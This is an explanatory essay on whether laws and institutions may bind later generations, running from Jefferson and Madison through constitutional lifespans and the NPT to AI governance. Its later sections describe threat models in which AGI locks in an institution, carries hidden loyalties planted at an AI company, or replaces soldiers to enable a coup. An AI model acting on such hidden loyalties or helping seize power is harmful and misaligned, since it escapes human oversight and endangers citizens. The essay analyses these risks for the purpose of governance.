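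Jefferson began with debt, arguing that if a man could charge his land with debts that his successors had to pay, he could use up the income of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought a whole society had no more right to do this than its individual members. He then imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one.

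Real generations overlap, so Jefferson turned to a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He supposed that this many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. The society would always contain 348,417 adults over 21, and half of those adults alive on any given day would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Because the number of adults stays constant, half the adults by then would be people who were too young to have a say when a law was passed at the start of that period. The term depends on how long people live, and would be twenty-nine and a half years if everyone died at exactly 80.

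Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He argued that the power of the living to repeal a law they dislike is no substitute for expiry, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A bad law may therefore survive against the wishes of most people unless it lapses automatically and needs their support to continue.

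Jefferson's argument has trouble with people who come of age the day after a vote and must live for almost nineteen years under a law they had no part in making. If that wrongs nobody, because a majority may bind everyone, Jefferson needs to explain why the law becomes an act of force once the majority who made it have died. David Hume had already noticed the underlying problem in a 1748 essay. He wrote that human generations, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, do not replace one another all at once, so newcomers must largely conform to the constitution they find.

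### Madison's reply

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison divided a society's acts into constitutions, commitments such as public debts, and ordinary laws, and he objected to applying Jefferson's rule to each.

If a constitution expired on a fixed date and people failed to agree on a new one, the country might be left with no government. Regular contests over its replacement would also create factions that might not otherwise exist. The living inherit improvements as well as debts. If a country borrows to repel a conquest that would have harmed later generations, it is fair to ask those generations to share the cost. Madison's test was whether the debts passed on exceed the benefits.

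If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them. Madison predicted violent struggles between people who wanted to revive the old rights and people who wanted to redesign them. He also expected property to lose value as the expiry date approached, and people to work less steadily. Jefferson had argued that factions make it hard to repeal a bad law, and Madison replied that the same factions would make it hard to renew a good one. Neither default is neutral, since Jefferson's favours those who gain when a law lapses and Madison's favours those who gain when it stays.

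Madison preferred the usual doctrine that people tacitly assent to established laws unless they explicitly dissent. Without tacit assent, he argued, even majority rule would not bind people who had never agreed to it. This defence works much better for ordinary laws than for entrenched ones. If a majority can repeal a law and doesn't, its inaction is some evidence of consent. But most people may object to a law for decades and be unable to repeal it if repeal requires the agreement of three-quarters of the states.

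Madison had raised a further objection in February 1788, in *Federalist* No. 49, one of the essays defending the new federal constitution. Jefferson had proposed a constitution for Virginia that would let any two branches of government call a convention to alter it or correct breaches of it. Madison replied that every such appeal to the people implies some defect in the government, so frequent appeals would deprive the government of "that veneration which time bestows on every thing". He said that a nation of philosophers could do without this veneration, but that such a nation was as unlikely as Plato's philosopher kings.

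For Madison, reverence for the constitution was a means of getting people to keep to it. This reverence depends on the constitution's age rather than its merit, so unless long survival is evidence of quality, as Burke thought, people will come to revere a bad constitution as readily as a good one.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. They estimate that the average one lasts 17 years, that half have ended by age 18, and that only 19 per cent reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives the age by which half have ended as 19, the same as Jefferson's figure.

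The match is a coincidence. Jefferson wanted each generation to choose its own institutions, but the usual threats to a constitution are wars, coups and rulers who want to escape its limits. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil replaced a three-year-old constitution that would have prevented his re-election. By the time of the 2007 study, the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, most of them under authoritarian governments. Replacing constitutions often in this way gives the living no more control than they had before.

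The figures give Madison some support. The risk that a constitution will be replaced peaks at about ten and thirty-five years, and constitutions seem to become secure only at almost fifty. If veneration is the reason, it takes about two generations to form. But constitutions that suited their countries from the start would also be more likely to reach fifty, whether or not anyone revered them.

Elkins and colleagues found that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. Part of this gap comes from how they define survival, because they count a constitution as surviving however much it changes, provided the changes follow its own procedure. South Korea has overhauled its constitution this way several times, but most amended constitutions remain very similar to their earlier versions. Ginsburg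 and Melton added a more serious qualification in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), where they found that a country's habits of amendment predict constitutional change better than its formal rule does. Relaxing the rule might therefore do little to prolong a particular constitution's life. Even so, there is no good reason to assume that making a constitution harder to amend will help it last.

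Elkins and colleagues do not treat longevity as an end in itself. They suspect that it is good for democracy and investment, but say their comparisons cannot establish cause and effect. In the book's conclusion, they acknowledge that periodic replacement may also have benefits.

### Three reasons to entrench

Entrenchment can make people's expectations more secure. Hume thought that rules of property benefit everyone by making possession stable. Jeremy Bentham went further and argued that civil law should mainly protect expectations, because people care about their future and cannot plan for it if the law may upset their plans at any time. A farmer will not plant an orchard that takes ten years to bear fruit if parliament might take the land in five.

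But Bentham also attacked irrevocable laws, arguing that they let the dead overrule people who know more about the circumstances. The two views are compatible, because a government can change a law and still protect expectations by giving notice or compensating those who lose by the change. Both measures protect people who already hold something, whether or not they should. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

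Entrenchment may also protect minorities. If 60 per cent of voters want to close the schools of the other 40 per cent, a two-thirds requirement will stop them. The same rule would also stop a 60 per cent majority from removing a privilege that the minority should never have had. In early 1861, fifteen of the thirty-four American states permitted slavery. Since a constitutional amendment needed approval from three-quarters of the states, those fifteen could have blocked an amendment abolishing it until there were sixty states.

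The third reason is precommitment. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. A people might forbid censorship in calm times because it expects to want censorship during a war. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster developed this comparison in the 1970s but later came to doubt it, since constitution-makers often want to bind other people rather than themselves. Ulysses also knew that his later judgment would be worse. When a later generation rejects a rule after long debate, it may simply disagree with the founders, and nobody can assume that the founders' judgment was better.

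### The argument from fallibility

Kant argued in 1784 that no age may bind the next in a way that prevents it from correcting its errors, and he called the attempt a crime against human nature. He was writing about religious creeds. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains a fuller argument, also about opinions rather than constitutions. Mill said that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. He did not want people to stop acting on what they believe, but he thought they could do so with confidence only if others were free to prove them wrong. An argument against entrenchment in the same spirit runs as follows:

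1. People can be mistaken about justice, even when they feel certain and nearly everyone agrees with them.
2. A mistaken rule goes on doing harm until somebody corrects it.
3. People discover such mistakes through experience and open discussion, so later generations will often be better placed to recognise them.
4. An entrenched rule is hard to correct even after most people have recognised the mistake.
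5. People therefore have a reason to keep the means of correction, and this reason grows with the length of time that a mistake would last.

Entrenchment should particularly concern anyone who thinks stability is good only in a just order, because it keeps an order in place whether or not that order is just.

Later generations are fallible too, and may repeal a good rule if it is not entrenched. A calculation with invented figures shows how this risk compares with the risk of entrenching an unjust rule. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a rule is unjust, and that people free to repeal an unjust rule would take twenty years to do it. Entrenching the rule for a century then raises the expected years of injustice from two to ten. But there is a nine-in-ten chance that the rule is just, and without entrenchment people might abandon it for *x* years of the century, an expected loss of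 0.9*x* years. Entrenchment is worthwhile only if 0.9*x* is more than 8, so *x* must be about nine or more.

If the rule were entrenched for only twenty years, a mistaken rule would last no longer than it otherwise would, so even a small risk of wrongful repeal would justify entrenching it. Entrenching it for a long time needs much stronger evidence that later generations will wrongly repeal it.

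The third premise is the weakest, because people also forget what their grandparents learned, and they learn little where a government controls what they can read. This suggests an exception. If a majority wrongly lowers a tax, the next parliament can raise it again, but a majority that abolishes elections and closes the opposition's newspapers removes the means of discovering and correcting its mistake. In the calculation, *x* might then be the rest of the century. Mill allowed a similar exception when he denied that anyone can validly sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up his freedom.

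### Two clauses

Two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament can amend most of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, adopted in 1949, and they have done so often. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment affecting the division of the country into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democracy under the rule of law. The drafters remembered March 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote met the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, but the government had arrested many of the Communist deputies, and armed Nazis surrounded the deputies who attended.

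Congress approved the Corwin Amendment on 2 March 1861 in its *Joint Resolution to amend the Constitution of the United States*. It would have barred any future amendment from giving Congress power to abolish or interfere with the "domestic institutions" of a state, including slavery. Two days later Lincoln said he was willing to make this protection "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified the amendment, but the Civil War ended the process, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

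The Corwin Amendment would have bound later generations less tightly than Lincoln's words imply. Albert (2013), in *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment*, points out that it did not forbid its own repeal. It also restricted only the powers of Congress, so an amendment could have let the president or a referendum abolish slavery. Bryant also concludes that a later amendment could have repealed it. But its supporters meant it to reassure slaveholders permanently, which is enough to make it a test case for the arguments.

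The three reasons for entrenchment do not distinguish the two clauses very well. Slaveholders had built their fortunes on the expectation that slavery would continue, and they feared becoming a permanent minority. They could even have presented the amendment as a precommitment to keep the peace. Anyone who uses these reasons to defend only Article 79(3) has to say whose expectations deserve protection and which minority is in danger, which are questions about justice.

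The fallibility argument does better. The Corwin Amendment would have made a mistake harder to correct, and the four million people who suffered most from it could not vote to correct it. Article 79(3) mainly protects people's ability to correct mistakes. Protecting democracy does this directly, and protecting dignity does it in part, because people whom the state can enslave, torture or kill at will cannot safely tell others that a law is unjust.

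The fit is imperfect because dignity also protects people who will never take part in politics, such as someone in a permanent coma, and a country could correct its mistakes without being a federation. The argument also assumes that everyone's complaint counts. A slaveholder who denied this could say that white citizens already had all the means of correction they needed. So even this test relies on one judgment about justice, though people have better reason to trust it than most, since those who rejected it usually had to stop the other side from speaking.

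No clause can stop soldiers from dissolving a parliament, but Elkins and colleagues argue that a written constitution can help citizens and officials act together by showing them what counts as a violation. In 1933 the German government could present its new power as a lawful amendment. Under Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, a judge or civil servant asked to accept such an amendment would know that it was void and that colleagues knew it too.

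### Entrenching the procedure

This suggests entrenching a procedure for revision and leaving its results open. The American constitution comes close to doing this. Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution* that a choice's validity under it depends only on whether people followed the required procedure, not on whether the choice was right, and that every rule in it can be amended. A generation that entrenches only a procedure does not dictate its successors' decisions. It may even leave them freer, just as a fixed rule for counting votes lets an assembly decide things it otherwise could not.

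But founders can also be wrong about procedures. The American amendment procedure gave slave states a veto, while enslaved people had no say. It also provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. California has more than sixty times Wyoming's population, but each has two senators. Californians who think this is unfair are bound by a decision made in 1787, and they can't correct it any more easily just because it concerns a procedure.

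Procedures can also stop working even when nobody changes them. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, argues that the American constitution has been effectively unamendable since 1971. She attributes this largely to political polarisation and to originalism, the view that judges should follow a constitution's original meaning. The only amendment since then, ratified in 1992, was one Madison proposed in 1789. Amendments need ratification by three-quarters of the states, which was difficult but achievable when the parties' views overlapped, but may be practically impossible when each party controls more than a quarter of the states.

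Entrenching a procedure therefore weakens the fallibility objection but does not escape it. The objection is weakest against a general principle, such as the requirement that governments face free elections, because later generations can change the voting system, the chambers and the amendment rule itself without violating the principle. Someone must still decide what the principle forbids. In 1970 Germany's constitutional court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without review by the ordinary courts, though three judges dissented because they thought it violated Article 79(3). Judges can correct or weaken an unamendable clause by reinterpreting it.

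For most other rules, delaying a change can give much of the protection that prohibiting it would. Sweden normally requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. This gives people time to plan and protects them against a sudden panic, but a majority that still wants the change after the election can make it. Since 1846, New York's constitution has required a vote about every twenty years on whether to hold a convention to revise it. If the voters refuse, as they did in 2017, the constitution stays in force, so the state runs no risk of the interregnum that Madison feared. Jefferson might still have complained that the old rules win by default, but the interval is close to the nineteen years he proposed.

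## Lasting authority over nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence

Slowing down a change gives people time to correct mistakes, but this is little help if the first mistake is a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have posed this problem since 1945, because a single failure of control could kill millions within hours. For more than fifty years, governments have tried to limit these weapons to a few countries, relying mainly on a treaty that is almost impossible to amend. Some writers want equally durable authority over artificial intelligence (AI). Others fear that AI will make any authority, good or bad, too hard to remove.

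### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten other countries, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working.

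The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states should first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hobbes would have approved of abolishing the veto, since a state that can block its own punishment can't be forced to keep its promise. But the two sides faced Rawls's assurance problem, and neither would go first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

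### Five recognised powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is less ambitious. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In Article VI, all members agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

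The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years, longer than Jefferson would have allowed, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, must approve any amendment, so each of the five can veto a change to the rule that gives them their status. Leaving the treaty is easier than amending it, since any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

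Defenders of the treaty argue that it has made the world more stable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. A country can forgo the bomb more easily if it expects its neighbours to do the same, and that expectation would be weaker if the treaty came up for renewal every few years. The treaty has also recovered from shocks. When inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, a member, had secretly been working on a bomb, the IAEA drew up stricter inspection rules.

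The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since many rely on American protection and others never wanted such an expensive weapon. The defence is also purely instrumental, because its supporters value a settled list of nuclear powers only for making nuclear war less likely. They could not object to a different list that worked equally well.

Critics complain that the treaty divides countries into two classes. After India's nuclear tests of 1998, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid". China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested in 1964, and India does not because it first tested in 1974, but these dates don't show which country is more trustworthy. The five nuclear-weapon states are much like Kant's farmer, who fences a field and tells her equals to stay off it, except that most other countries have signed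 an agreement not to acquire nuclear weapons. They signed partly in return for Article VI, so the best answer to the complaint is that the inequality is temporary.

That answer becomes less convincing with each decade. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow agreed to reductions, but none of the five has disarmed. In 2017 a group of 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, which took effect in January 2021. It formally removes the inequality, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

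NPT members hold regular conferences to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Others at the conference said that American diplomats insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

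Another dispute bears more on the complaint about unequal standing. The United States, Russia and China criticised one another's nuclear policies at the conference, but Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed or weakened a statement that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously and the Iran war.

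Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, pointed out that the members' legal obligations remain in force. She also warned the five nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their commitments if the five did not keep theirs. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that members still support the treaty strongly in words but do little to carry it out. The NPT has persisted, but its stability would be truly tested only if several countries considered leaving at once. So even someone who values the treaty only as a means to peace has a reason to want the five to disarm further.

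### How AI could make an institution last

Countries can leave the NPT because people run their governments, and people change their minds or die and make way for others. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, could remove this limit. It would then be possible to lock in an institution, entrenching it so strongly that later generations could not in practice reverse it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

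1. Founders die, and they cannot fully control what their successors will value. But AGI systems are digital, so an institution could store their goals exactly, keep many copies and correct any that changed.
2. Written rules become unclear as circumstances change. AGI systems could hold a far more detailed account of what the founders wanted and apply it to cases the founders never imagined.
3. Officials and soldiers may turn against an institution. If AGI systems with the institution's goals did this work, nobody with the power to rebel would want to.
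4. Foreign enemies may destroy an institution, but one with overwhelming economic and military power could stop rivals from emerging.
5. Natural disasters would destroy only some of the copies if the institution kept them far apart.

They conclude that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

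The first step is the most secure. Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of its founding instructions, and once a year it corrects any that differ from the majority. Each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in any year. If the copies are damaged independently, most of them will be damaged in the same year only about once in two billion years. But extra copies don't protect against a fault they all share or a saboteur who can reach them all.

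The philosopher William MacAskill describes how the scheme might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and puts it in charge of all military and police robots. As the working systems learn and change, the original AGI periodically checks whether they still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

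Constant upheaval in the past does not show that a lasting political order is impossible. As MacAskill says, a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. However, such an order would have to be far more stable than any in history. If an order faces the same risk of collapse, *h*, every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Half of all written constitutions have ended by about age 19, which corresponds to an annual risk of 3.6 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order would need a risk about 50,000 times lower. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, it would have an even chance of lasting only about 700 years.

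Several things could undo a locked-in institution: a rival might defeat it before it became dominant, its leaders might decide to change it, or the AGI systems might have the wrong goals from the start. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), acknowledge that there is no widely agreed way to ensure that advanced AI has the goals its makers intend. If they are right, AGI systems meant to preserve a constitution forever might enforce a misunderstanding of it.

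Other writers have doubts about the evidence. Holden Karnofsky had argued that transformative AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls this one of the weakest points in his case and describes his own discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes one possible outcome in which not much happens after AGI is built, because progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

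Lock-in is also hard to define exactly. If it means a state that nobody can leave, it excludes societies whose rulers could change them but never will. Finnveden and colleagues therefore call a feature locked in once it has become much clearer how it will turn out in the long run. But by this definition, a society might be locked in even if it kept changing. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for lasting dominance. The winner's government might change a great deal over the centuries, even though its victory had settled much about the future.

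In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson takes value lock-in to mean that the values that control people's actions stop changing, and complains that MacAskill uses the term to lump together different things. The cause of lock-in matters because different causes need different remedies. If a tyrant has stopped values from changing, people could restore change by removing him, but this would not work if competition had eliminated every society with different values.

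### Lock-in and the value of stability

Lock-in is a clearer test than ancient Sparta of whether stability is good in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might one day program their automated armies to enforce a treaty, which could then last even if both came to regret it. Suppose the treaty no longer protected anyone, and everybody on both sides wanted to end it. Someone who values stability only as a means could see no good in the treaty lasting, while someone who values it unconditionally would have to say that this still counted for something, which is hard to believe.

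A regime might also avoid regret by designing its subjects. MacAskill thinks the people of a future dictatorship would probably endorse their ruler, because the ruler would have chosen their preferences. Such an order would seem to be inherently stable by Weithman's distinction, since it would have produced the allegiance it rested on. But every society shapes its children to some extent, so Rawls and Williams need to explain what is wrong with shaping people in this way.

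Williams answers that people's acceptance of power does not justify it if the same power produced that acceptance. Rawls could add that these subjects, unlike citizens of a well-ordered society, cannot freely examine their principles and reject them. Both answers imply that allegiance matters only if people could have withheld it.

Jefferson relied on death to free each generation from the one before it. MacAskill warns that digital minds or much longer lives might let the same people stay in power indefinitely. He also considers whether moral progress needs new people who have not simply inherited their elders' opinions. If it does, a society could lose its means of correcting mistakes even if its laws stayed the same.

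### Ruling with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it much easier for a tyrant to gain power in the first place, by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs. Hobbes asked what would force the army to obey, a problem that a ruler with an army of robots might no longer have.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup or attack the government's computers. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties,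 and that no small group has exclusive access.

They may underestimate how much a ruler would still depend on other people. Robots need fuel and spare parts, and the workers who supply these could strike unless machines had replaced them too. Foreign governments and rival companies would also have reason to intervene. The ruler would also have to trust the AI systems completely, and would have nobody left to protect him if they turned against him.

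These obstacles might be enough to stop a coup today, but they matter less as machines take over more of the economy. A leading country or company might also pull further ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which two economies follow the same growth path, but one starts one unit of time earlier. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if each economy's size is e^(*t*²), the ratio at time *t* is e^(2*t* + 1). The leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, although it has done nothing to hold the other back. It is uncertain whether any economy would grow this way for long.

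The same technology could also protect a just political order. Robots designed to obey the law might refuse the illegal commands that human soldiers sometimes obey. But it would be hard to decide who should design the robots and interpret the law for them, because those people could take over the state more easily than any general can now.

### The case for strong governance

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries that the world may have too little lasting authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky so far, because nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce, and physicists could not have known this in advance. If anyone could have made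 a bomb from some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current, few cities would have survived.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology continues to advance, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from planning an attack, no global authority can solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and some people would carry out even the most destructive attack. If 100,000 people could make a nuclear bomb at home, and one in a million of them would use it in any given year, the chance of at least one attack would be nearly 10 per cent a year. If ten million people could make one, there would be about ten attacks a year.

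This resembles Hobbes's point that the weakest can kill the strongest. He did not apply it to states, because he thought rival kings still protected their subjects' livelihoods. A black ball would undermine that protection, because one unprotected country could endanger everyone.

Bostrom considered drastic remedies, including a system in which everybody constantly wears a device that records what they do. He did not recommend building it now, and he recognised that it could make tyranny easier. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century, and the tyrant could then watch everyone who might resist. From the first day, the system would also certainly harm people who value privacy, whereas nobody knows whether there is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

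Better defences might be enough for some dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for engineered diseases by stockpiling protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lights that kill germs indoors. But they note that an attacker can currently build and use a swarm of drones much more cheaply than anyone can defend against it, so better defences will not always be an option.

Even if Bostrom is right that some technologies need strong control for as long as they exist, this doesn't mean that the same people should always exercise it. A permanent fire brigade, for example, still replaces its chiefs. The argument from fallibility is especially strong here, because people would be designing the controls before they understood the technology.

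### One authority for all frontier AI

Suppose that training any of the most capable AI systems required a licence from an international authority. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) should oversee the most powerful AI projects. The authority considered here would only issue licences, whereas Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses a single international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

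The table compares three designs. In the "closed club", the United States and China run the authority and license only companies that already have frontier systems. In the other two, all states follow the same rules and review them every ten years, but only one of these gives the authority power to shut down unlicensed data centres anywhere. None of the four philosophers discussed how to govern AI, so these verdicts are inferences from their arguments.

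| Design | Hobbes | Kant | Williams | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed club | Good, if it keeps people safe | Wrong, because some states bind their equals | Illegitimate for those it excludes | A modus vivendi at best |
| Common rules, enforced | Good, if the authority can defeat any state | Acceptable among states that freely joined | Legitimate while the danger is real | Could become stable for the right reasons |
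| Common rules, not enforced | Useless | Acceptable as a first step | Little to justify, but little protection | Too little assurance |

Hobbes would judge the authority only by whether it protected people. He would not mind that two countries controlled it, but he would doubt that it could control AI and leave everything else to national governments. To shut down a data centre in a country with a large army, the authority would need a larger army, which would make it something close to a world government. If it borrowed soldiers from member states, those states could withdraw them.

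Kant would care about how the authority was established. He thought individuals may force one another to live under common laws, but on the usual reading he denied that states may do this to each other, because each already has its own lawful constitution. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a voluntary federation, and he feared that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". So Kant could accept the unenforced rules that Hobbes would dismiss, and he would reject the closed club even if it worked perfectly.

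For Williams, it matters how the authority could justify itself to the people it stops. If an engineer in Nairobi asked why she may not train a system when a company in California may, the closed club could answer only that she was too late. Under common rules, the authority could give her a better answer, that an unsafe system could kill her along with everyone else. But it would have to show that the danger was real, and it would lose this justification if the danger passed. It also could not rely on public support if people had formed their views by asking AI systems that it had licensed and shaped.

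In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife, but he allowed peoples to form cooperative organisations on fair terms. He would want countries to support an authority over nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence because they thought its rules fair, not just because the United States and China happened to be equally strong.

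Chung's model of constitution-making shows why the ten-year review matters for Rawls. In the earlier example, cooperation could survive if up to about 18 per cent of the parties were unreasonable. If subjugation were permanent and the loss from it were 99 instead of 9, that limit would fall to about 2 per cent. Being able to revise or leave an agreement reduces what a party could lose by trusting the wrong people, so it may make agreement easier to reach. Baruch's plan had no such safeguard for a Soviet government that expected to be in the minority.

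Hobbes would worry that every review gives states an opportunity to quarrel, and he might be right if they were already close to war. But as the earlier break-even calculation showed, the longer an order will last, the more its quality matters relative to the losses involved in establishing it. It would therefore be unwise to create a permanent authority just because it could be set up quickly.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing authority instead. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, beside the people, the state and private enterprise, and calls for federal institutions in which each can check the others. This would make it harder for anyone to capture the whole system. But the proposal assumes liberal-democratic states with market economies and leaves authoritarian countries for separate study. It is therefore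 a better answer to the danger of a coup than to Bostrom's black ball, which could come from any country.

### What the arrangements of 2026 entrench

No government had created anything like this authority by early October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It gives the companies no exclusive right to build advanced AI, so new competitors can enter without permission.

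The agreement between the United States and China is looser still. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. Either government can end the talks at any time. The talks could eventually lead to a closed club, but they could also provide the assurance that any wider agreement would need.

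Laws are more binding, but legislatures can change them. The European Union's AI Act took effect in 2024, and within two years the EU had postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large developers of frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) describes its final form. The state legislature can amend the act by ordinary majority, and Congress could override it. Hobbes would consider all of this far too weak, but Jefferson would be glad that people can still change their minds.

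The leading companies are more likely to entrench themselves through their advantages than through these rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that frontier companies could buy up the best sites for generating power, file very broad patents and use their influence to shape regulation. Rules that are easy to change do little to prevent this, and a company that becomes powerful enough may stop legislators from changing them. A future licensing law could entrench these companies further by reserving frontier AI for those that had already built it by a certain date, as the NPT reserved nuclear weapons for countries that had tested one before 1967.
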